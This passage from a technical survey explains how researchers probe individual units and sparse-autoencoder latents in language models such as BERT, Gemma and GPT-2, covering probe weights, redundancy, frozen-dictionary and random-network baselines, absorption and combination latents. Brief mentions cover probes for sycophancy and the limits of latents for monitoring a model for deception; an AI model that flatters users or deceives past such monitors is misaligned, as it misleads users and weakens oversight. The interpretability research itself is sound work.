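Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, had earlier built up sets of units one at a time, always adding the unit that most improved predictions on held-out data. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 units in this way would mean training more than 37,000 probes. Their solution was a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, it estimates the mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v of the activation vectors, and assumes that these vectors follow a normal distribution N. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

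p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, Σ_u),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all values u. To restrict the probe to certain units, one deletes the other units' entries from each mean and their rows and columns from each covariance matrix.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to grammatical properties such as tense, number and case in 36 languages. The probe needed about 35 dimensions of multilingual BERT's last layer to capture most of the information it could find, but only about 10 dimensions of fastText vectors. With two dimensions, the fastText probe captured about 31% of the label's entropy, around twice as much as the BERT probe. With 50 dimensions, the gap was only about 5 percentage points. The number of units that carry the information also varies between properties. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports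 that information about verbs occupies many units, while information about interjections occupies few.

The figure of 35 depends partly on the probe, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution. When they do not, adding a unit can lower the estimated information, although the true information can never fall. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found such decreases and attributed them to this assumption.

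The number of units needed to read a property also depends on the choice of coordinates. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages features to align with individual units during training. Gurnee and colleagues tested this and found that individual units predicted compound words better than random combinations of units did. The outputs that layers pass on have no such nonlinearity. Rotating these outputs and adjusting the later weights to match should leave the network working much as before, but a property that one unit held could then take hundreds of units to read.

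### Why probe weights are a poor map

A quicker approach is to train one probe on the whole layer and look for the units with large weights. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed why this can fail for brain recordings, and the same mathematics applies to a network's activations.

Suppose unit 1 carries a signal plus noise, h₁ = s + n, and unit 2 carries only the same noise, h₂ = n. Let s and n be independent, each with variance 1. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal weights are w = (1, −1). The weights are equal in magnitude, but unit 2 contains no signal, and the probe uses it only to cancel the noise in unit 1.

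Haufe and colleagues convert weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each unit varies with the probe's output:

a = Σw / Var(wᵀh),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Unit 1 has variance 1 + 1 = 2, unit 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share the noise. The first entry of Σw is therefore 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the second is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The probe's output is s, which has variance 1, so the activation pattern is (1, 0). It correctly places the signal in unit 1 alone.

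An uninformative unit can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average activity on channel 1 but not on channel 2, yet the ideal weights give channel 2 twice as much weight as channel 1. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

Weights can also be zero for units that contain the signal. If units 1 and 2 both equal s, a probe can read s perfectly with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½). The activation pattern is (1, 1) in all three cases.

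Recent papers still draw conclusions from small weights. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on activations of Gemma 2 models. The weights clustered near zero without large outliers, which the paper takes to show that most of these units carry less signal. But the weights would look the same if the property were spread over thousands of units, and this probe was more accurate than the probe on sparse autoencoder latents that the paper prefers for interpretation. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found very few weights above 10⁻⁵ in probes for numbers on the middle layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, while probes on OLMo 7B and a Phi model were less sparse. The Llama result shows that a few weights are enough to read numbers, but not that the rest of the activation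 vector lacks the information.

Activation patterns and accuracy curves can also indicate different units. In the example with shared noise, the best probe on unit 1 alone explains half the variance of s, and a probe on both units explains all of it. The accuracy curve makes the signal look spread over two units, though only unit 1 contains it. Choosing units by mean difference would instead leave out unit 2, which the probe needs to explain all the variance.

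### Good probes and good choices of units

Studies that rank units by importance often use one probe to make the ranking and then judge the ranking by how accurate the same probe is on the top k units. A high score can then come from a good choice of units or simply from a good probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two by swapping rankings between probes. They compared three rankings:

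- The linear ranking, a method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), orders units by the size of their weights in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking is the order in which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' method selects units.
- Probeless, their own method, trains no probe. It computes each unit's average activation for every value of the property and adds up the absolute differences between these averages.

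When a label has two values, Probeless ranks units by the difference in their mean activation between those values. The activation pattern of a linear probe fitted by least squares gives the same ranking, because a unit's covariance with the label is proportional to that difference.

Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear and a Gaussian probe with each ranking of units, its reverse and a random ranking, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in multilingual BERT. In almost half of the combinations, every original ranking beat the random one, which beat every reversed one. In the rest, one probe (sometimes the Gaussian, sometimes the linear) did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own ranking. Once the sets of units were large enough, the Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear one, so some of its accuracy probably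 came from memorising words.

A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for each. With small sets of units, the linear probe was more accurate on those chosen by the Gaussian ranking than on those with the largest weights in its own ranking. One reason may be that, as in the example with shared noise, a unit that cancels noise can have a large weight but is useless in a small set that leaves out the unit whose noise it cancels.

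The units that best reveal a property may also differ from those the network uses. To test this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top units' activations from the average for one value, such as masculine, towards the average for another. They then counted how often BERT predicted a form of the same word with the property changed. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 Probeless units produced this change in 37% of predictions, compared with 29% for 50 units from the linear ranking and 25% for 80 from the Gaussian ranking. Probeless also did best in most other cases, although it had usually been the weakest of the three for probing.

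However, the test is biased towards Probeless. It moves each unit in proportion to the difference between the two averages, and Probeless selects the units with the largest differences. With the same number of units, Probeless therefore tends to change the activations more than the other rankings do. Some of its lead may come from these larger changes rather than from a better choice of units.

### Telling local, redundant and distributed codes apart

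A curve that is flat from k = 1 shows that one unit is enough, but hundreds of others may carry the same information. BERT seems to have many redundant units, since setting about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 to zero left the output unchanged in most of Antverg and Belinkov's experiments.

Three invented layers show how to detect such redundancy. Each has 100 units, the signal s has variance 1, and all the noise is independent. In the local layer, unit 1 carries s plus noise with variance 0.05, and the other units carry only noise. In the redundant layer, every unit carries s plus its own noise with variance 0.05. In the distributed layer, every unit carries s plus its own noise with variance 10. The best linear probe on k units that carry the signal with noise variance v explains k/(k + v) of the variance of s:

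| Units given to the probe | Local | Redundant | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 95% | 100% | 91% |
| The best one | 95% | 95% | 9% |
| The best ten | 95% | 100% | 50% |
| All except the best one | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| Ten chosen at random | Usually 0% | 100% | 50% |

A probe on the whole layer does well for the local, redundant and distributed layers alike. A probe on the best single unit does worse on the distributed layer than on the other two. Removing that unit and retraining lowers accuracy on the local layer but not on the redundant one. In a real network, one can keep removing the best unit and retraining until accuracy falls. Gurnee and colleagues recommend such repeated pruning because a sparse probe can overlook redundant units. In their data on compound words, one to five units usually stood out, but each of the 50 best units predicted well on its own.

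Earlier work had claimed that a tiny set of units predicts hallucination, the generation of unsupported or false content. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found signs of redundancy in a more recent model, Gemma 3 4B. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. A probe with an L1 penalty then selected between 4 and 10 of the model's 348,160 feed-forward units, depending on the dataset. Its AUROC was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions from web searches.

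Of the 22 units chosen across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unit the probe had not chosen. The selection also changed when Cavus and colleagues retrained the probe on resampled data. They measured its stability by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units two sets share divided by the number of distinct units in the two sets combined. The averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. For example, two sets of eight units that share five have a similarity of 5/11, or 0.45. At most a quarter of the units chosen with the L1 penalty were among the top units under an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated units.

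Redundancy would produce this result, because an L1 penalty tends to pick one of several similar units more or less arbitrarily. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variance unshared. Removing the chosen units and retraining the probe would test for redundancy more directly.

Cavus and colleagues also report that the chosen units affect the model's answers, but their evidence is weak. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not depend on which units they chose. Their significance test compared the altered model with the original one, not with the random control.

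Selection looks more stable in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which used probes to search 9,216 units for those that distinguish AI-written text. Depending on which model wrote the text, 45 to 62 units recurred in at least 12 of 15 runs. A probe using only these units was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the study's main probe. The average Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was 0.67 to 0.76. The study calls this highly stable because random sets would score about 0.004, but Cavus and colleagues treat anything below 0.7 as a warning sign.

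Even perfectly stable selection would not show that a code is local. If one unit in the redundant layer had slightly less noise than the others, a probe with enough data would select it every time, although the other 99 units would carry nearly the same information. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the positions of units encoding expected reward carry over to other datasets and models. This transfer makes the selection less likely to be an accident of one dataset, but it doesn't rule out redundancy.

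A search confined to one layer can also miss small sets of units that work together across layers. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) compared changing units in a single layer with changing units throughout the network on 12 tasks. Changing 64 or more units in a single layer was enough to alter the model's behaviour effectively, but with fewer units, spreading them over several layers worked substantially better.

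## Sparse autoencoders and the tests of their features

Searching for a few units that represent a property fails when a layer represents properties as overlapping directions across hundreds of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such directions without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Many of the directions seem to match recognisable concepts, but it is hard to tell whether the original network uses them, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check them against.

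### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, with one entry for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc).

The function σ sets most entries to zero and never gives a negative number. The decoder then tries to rebuild h:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions, plus a constant. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

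‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant α, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. Training usually keeps each direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

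The first section's three directions, spaced 120° apart, give a small example. The encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and applies a ReLU, and the decoder uses the same directions. If only feature 1 is present, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is α. If features 1 and 2 are both present, their latents are each active at half strength, as before. The reconstruction has the right direction but half the length, and the loss is 1/4 + α.

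Several designs differ mainly in σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of inputs, which lets some inputs use more latents than others. JumpReLU keeps an entry if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent and otherwise sets it to zero.

### Matching latents to concepts

After training, the latents have numbers but no names. Researchers match them to concepts in several ways:

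- In automatic interpretation, a language model reads the texts that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
- With labelled examples, researchers can treat each latent as a classifier for the concept and keep the one with the best F1 score.
- They can also train a linear probe for the concept and look for the latent whose direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights.
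- As with units, a sparse probe can use the k latents with the largest mean difference.

A rule that matches each concept to a single latent can miss concepts that several latents encode together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of birds with a yellow head, crown or throat. One latent may encode "yellow" for all three attributes, while other latents encode the body part.

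Choosing a latent from a large dictionary also adds capacity, even if the final probe uses only that latent. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 latents that contain only independent noise. On n examples, each latent's correlation with a label is typically about 1/√n in size, but the largest of M such correlations is roughly √(2 ln M / n). For this SAE, the largest is about 0.15 with 1,000 examples and almost 0.5 with 100. A correlation of 0.5 would look like a discovery if a researcher had tested only one latent. The formula gives slightly high values, and real latents are neither independent nor normally distributed.

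Testing on held-out examples rules out latents that are pure noise, but not latents that are random functions of the activation vector. A noise latent that matched the original labels by luck has no correlation with new ones. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction of a given concept, but the best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.1. A latent with that direction correlates weakly with the concept, and the correlation persists on new examples. Researchers therefore need to compare a good score for the best latent with the score of the best latent from a random dictionary of the same size.

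### Recovering features that are known in advance

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, so the true list is known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation vector by adding about 20 of them, with strengths close to 1. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data.

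They measured explained variance and recovery. Explained variance is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For recovery, they found the highest cosine between each true feature's direction and that of any latent.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a hierarchical design called Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on active latents for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

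In a more realistic version, the features' probabilities of being active ranged from about 0.0003% to 6%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. With these probabilities, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the times any feature is active, which helps to explain how reconstruction could be good when recovery was so poor.

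The test is hard because the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical dot product of 0.1, so with 20 features active, interference changes each reading by about 0.45. A present feature has a reading of about 1, but dozens of the 3,180 absent ones will exceed that by chance. Even an encoder given every true direction could not pick out the right 20 with dot products alone. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions can be learned from such data, and the three failures show that explained variance is weak evidence of recovery.

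The features in this experiment were also independent, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues found the same ranking on a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three, although all four explained at least 77% of the variance.

### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training they restricted in one of three ways:

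- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 2024 language model with 2.6 billion parameters. In their summary, the restricted versions score 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 with full training, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing here measures the accuracy of a probe on the single best latent. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latents' values can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

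The restricted scores in that summary come from different versions. The fuller results for BatchTopK, with 160 active latents and three training runs per version, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
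| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version comes close to full training on every measure. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing but does much worse on probing. Guessing gets 0.50 on the probing tasks, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.72 is more than a quarter of the trained SAE's margin above chance. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder came close to full training, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

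Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons across two designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B. Fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than frozen versions on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. One of the 21 was against a frozen decoder that explained no variance and gave chance-level probing results. With three runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the versions are equal. The claim that frozen versions "match" trained ones is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small enough to be worrying, because a random dictionary should do far worse on a test that can show features were learned.

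How worrying these results are depends on what the frozen versions can still learn. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, so it can turn a latent with a random direction into a decent detector. With a frozen encoder, the decoder can learn which direction best goes with each random detector. The frozen decoder in the table isn't purely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. In the editing test, training also selects which latents to replace, and choosing from 73,728 latents can make up for many faults in the dictionary.

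The soft-frozen decoder can learn the most. Each latent must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a rotation of up to 37°. A latent can therefore combine 0.8 times its starting direction with 0.6 times a feature's direction, which raises its cosine with that feature from about 0 to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability of less than 10^−315 of lying within reach of any latent, and conclude that the directions can change only in vanishingly small ways. That conclusion is too strong, because a latent that can't represent a feature exactly can still learn a good deal about it.

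Raising the required cosine from 0.8 to 0.95 gave a better test, because a latent's cosine with a new feature could then reach only about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports the view that probing and editing scores depend little on the exact directions in the dictionary.

All these versions also read activations from the same trained model. The experiment therefore shows that high scores don't require a fully learned dictionary, but it can't show whether Gemma has the features that an ordinary SAE finds. Korznikov and colleagues describe the experiment as a criticism of the evaluation methods, and they recommend reporting the frozen versions' scores alongside those of any proposed new design.

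### Autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model and trained the SAE in full. This setup corresponds to the untrained baseline for supervised probes. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and TopK SAEs with 32 active latents.

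They tested each trained model alongside its starting weights and two versions with new random weights of the same average size as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained token embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model with its embeddings replaced by fresh noise at every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings.

They then scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In the larger models, random and trained networks scored similarly, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random networks.

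The automatic descriptions worked on random networks because many latents responded to single words. In a version of Pythia-6.9B with random weights, one latent in layer 12 was active on "small" and one in layer 24 on "tasks". Such latents are easy to describe, though the descriptions can still be wrong. For example, another latent was most active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about people or entities with authority over something.

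The text itself can supply this structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse features along new directions. An SAE can therefore find these features even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that random networks with a ReLU seemed to make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which explanation matters more in language models.

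They did find that trained networks differ from random ones in the entropy of a latent's activation across different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. The average entropy stayed low in random models but rose from layer to layer in trained ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

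The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of abstraction. The control's latents responded to many unrelated tokens, and no description fitted them. Only the trained models had latents that responded to a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks.

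### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE discovers features that are really in a network, another SAE with different random starting weights should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of about 131,000 latents were shared between runs. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

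Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, with 16,384 latents each, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

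Agreement depended on the design of the SAE:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose had also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, so TopK SAEs reconstruct better but agree less. The share of unstable latents fell at first with more training, but levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

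Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to concern fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, whereas latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently from run to run. This could explain the instability in GPT-2, though the experiment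 doesn't prove it.

This measure also separates trained from random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable ones, over a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score highly, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments. Agreement is therefore a useful extra check, though this result comes from one architecture.

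The GPT-2 results also limit how far the frozen-decoder argument applies. Korznikov and colleagues observed that after 10% of training, the directions in an ordinary SAE still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting directions, and suggested that SAEs may work mainly through small adjustments. But if two latents start in unrelated directions and both turn towards the same feature while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with their own starting directions, their cosine with each other is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below 0.7. The stable latents in GPT-2 must have moved much further, at least in those SAEs.

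Agreement between runs is also limited evidence, because all the runs minimise the same loss on the same data. If a misleading latent lowers that loss, every run may learn it.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

Another test is whether latents are useful for reading properties from a network. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on latents with probes on the original activations, using 113 binary classification datasets. The main experiments used the last token's activation vector in Gemma-2-9B.

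Each SAE probe was a linear classifier with an L1 penalty, fitted to 16 or 128 latents selected by mean difference. The five baselines included a linear probe and an MLP. To keep the comparison fair, the method for each dataset was chosen by validation score, first from the baselines alone and then with SAE probes added. Adding them changed the choice to an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and slightly lowered the average test score.

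Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts has less to learn. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, unbalanced the classes, and flipped up to half of the labels. None of these changes gave SAE probes an advantage on average. SAE probes also generalised worse in many tests that changed the kind of text. For example, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded mainly to the English words.

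Earlier work had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that pooled information from every token, and Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced a similar result. Pooled SAE probes beat an ordinary last-token probe on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But when the ordinary probe could also pool information across tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

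These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to improve classifiers when labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are real features. An SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activation vector, whereas an ordinary probe has access to all of it. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a perfect list of the model's features might help a probe only slightly.

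Defenders of SAEs reply that classification with known labels is the wrong use for them. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. A supervised probe can't do this, because someone has to choose its labels first.

Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed problems in two datasets through an SAE. In a dataset for telling AI-written from human text, a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mostly to full stops, which the AI texts were more likely to end with. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that seemed to detect bad grammar often did not match the labels, and many of those sentences were mislabelled. An ordinary probe could also reveal both problems.

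A latent also doesn't have to meet as high a standard when it is used for discovery. A researcher who uses a latent to form a hypothesis, such as "the AI texts end differently", can check that hypothesis directly in the data, whether or not the latent is a true feature of the model. But if the hypothesis is about what the model represents, the problems with frozen dictionaries and random networks apply again.

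### Absorption

Even a latent with a convincing description may fail on particular inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with hierarchical features, such as "starts with S" and "is the word 'short'", where the general feature is present whenever the specific one is.

They began with four features on perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The SAE now learned one latent that was active for feature 0 without feature 1, and another that was active for feature 1 and had a direction combining both. The first latent therefore looked like it tracked feature 0, but it was inactive whenever feature 1 was also present.

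This happens because the L1 penalty is lower when one latent represents both features. Suppose both features are present with value 1. Two separate latents, each with activation 1, give a perfect reconstruction and an L1 penalty of 2α. A single latent along the diagonal between the two directions also gives a perfect reconstruction, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41α. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the specific latent takes over part of the general latent's function.

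The same thing happens in language models. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most of them but not to "short", which activated a latent for that word. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

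Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set individual latents to zero. Zeroing the "short" latent affected the answer far more than zeroing any other. After they removed that latent's component along the probe's direction, zeroing the latent hardly changed the answer. The information about the letter S had therefore moved into the "short" latent.

Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds trained by others. No SAE latent matched the linear probe's average F1 score for first letters. SAEs with few active latents tended to learn latents that were usually right when active but missed many cases, while SAEs with many active latents had the opposite problem. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate absorption.

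A related effect, feature splitting, is less harmful. One SAE had separate latents for tokens starting with a capital L and a small l. A probe on both latents (k = 2) detected the letter much better than a probe on either one (k = 1), which revealed the split. Absorption is harder to spot because the exceptions can be spread over many latents, each responding to a single word. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent, which matters for anyone using latents to monitor a model for bias or deception.

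### Latents for combinations

The incentive behind absorption also applies to features that occur independently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) consider a network that represents three colours and three shapes. As in Olah's example of coloured shapes, six latents are enough for one per colour and one per shape, while nine allow one per combination. With nine, the code is sparser because a blue square activates one latent instead of two, but the dictionary has no latent for "blue" or for "square".

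This would mislead a search for single concepts. If the three shapes are equally common, the latent for "blue square" activates only on blue objects, but on just a third of them, so its F1 score for detecting blue is 0.5. A probe would need all three "blue" latents, so the curve of accuracy against k would suggest that colour is spread over several features, even if the network has a single direction for blue.

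Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2. They compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Some of the duplicates resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble the latents for "blue" and "square".

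Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, to test whether those directions could be broken down further. This meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The researchers conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not basic units, and that the best dictionary size depends on the task. Because a meta-SAE is itself an SAE, its decompositions need the same comparisons with random dictionaries as those of any other SAE.

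A latent for a pair can also be correct, since a network that solves the binding problem by giving every combination its own unit would produce such latents. Elhage and colleagues point out that a single red triangle raises no binding problem, and their work on superposition leaves binding aside. When a picture contains both a red triangle and a blue square, latents for the two pairs would keep them apart, but an SAE might learn such latents even if the network itself had no way to keep the pairs apart.

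One way to tell these cases apart is to add and subtract the decoder directions. If the network adds a colour direction to a shape direction, then taking the direction for "red square", subtracting "red circle" and adding "blue circle" should give the direction for "blue square", much as in the example with "king" and "queen". An SAE sets all decoder directions to length 1, so each must first be rescaled by its latent's typical activation. If the network has an unrelated direction for each pair, the result should not resemble "blue square".

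New combinations provide another test. The small SAE with three directions at 120° can show what may go wrong. Give it a fourth latent, for features 1 and 2 together, with the direction (1/2, √3/2). Let each latent's encoder double the dot product of h with its direction, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. The results are:

| Features present | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent for 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
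| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE reconstructs each activation vector in the first four rows perfectly with one active latent. If the training data contained only those cases, the loss would not reveal a problem. But when features 1 and 3 first occur together, no latent activates, even though the dictionary has one for each feature.

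The encoder is at fault here, because adding the directions of latents 1 and 3 would reconstruct the new vector exactly. A separate search for the sparsest combination of directions for each input would find these two directions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes a fixed encoder from this per-input search, and argues that both SAEs and linear probes fail to generalise to new combinations. The search would not help if the dictionary lacked latents for the parts.

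Experiments with known features can test for such failures directly. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) builds 50-dimensional activation vectors from 10, 50 or 100 known features and tests whether the latents' responses to combinations can be predicted from their responses to single features. Each feature is present 20% of the time, independently of the others, so combinations occur only by chance. The design can show how superposition affects the result, because 10 features can all be at right angles while 100 have to share dimensions. It is less informative about sparse features, because about 20 features are present at once when there are 100.

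Even when latents correspond to separate parts, their effects on the network's output may not be additive, because the decoder sums their directions but later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the contributions of two latents. The unit outputs 0 if one contribution is 1 and the other is 0, but it outputs 1 if both are 1. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests additivity by removing different subsets of latents from a model's activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

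## Testing whether a representation combines roles and fillers

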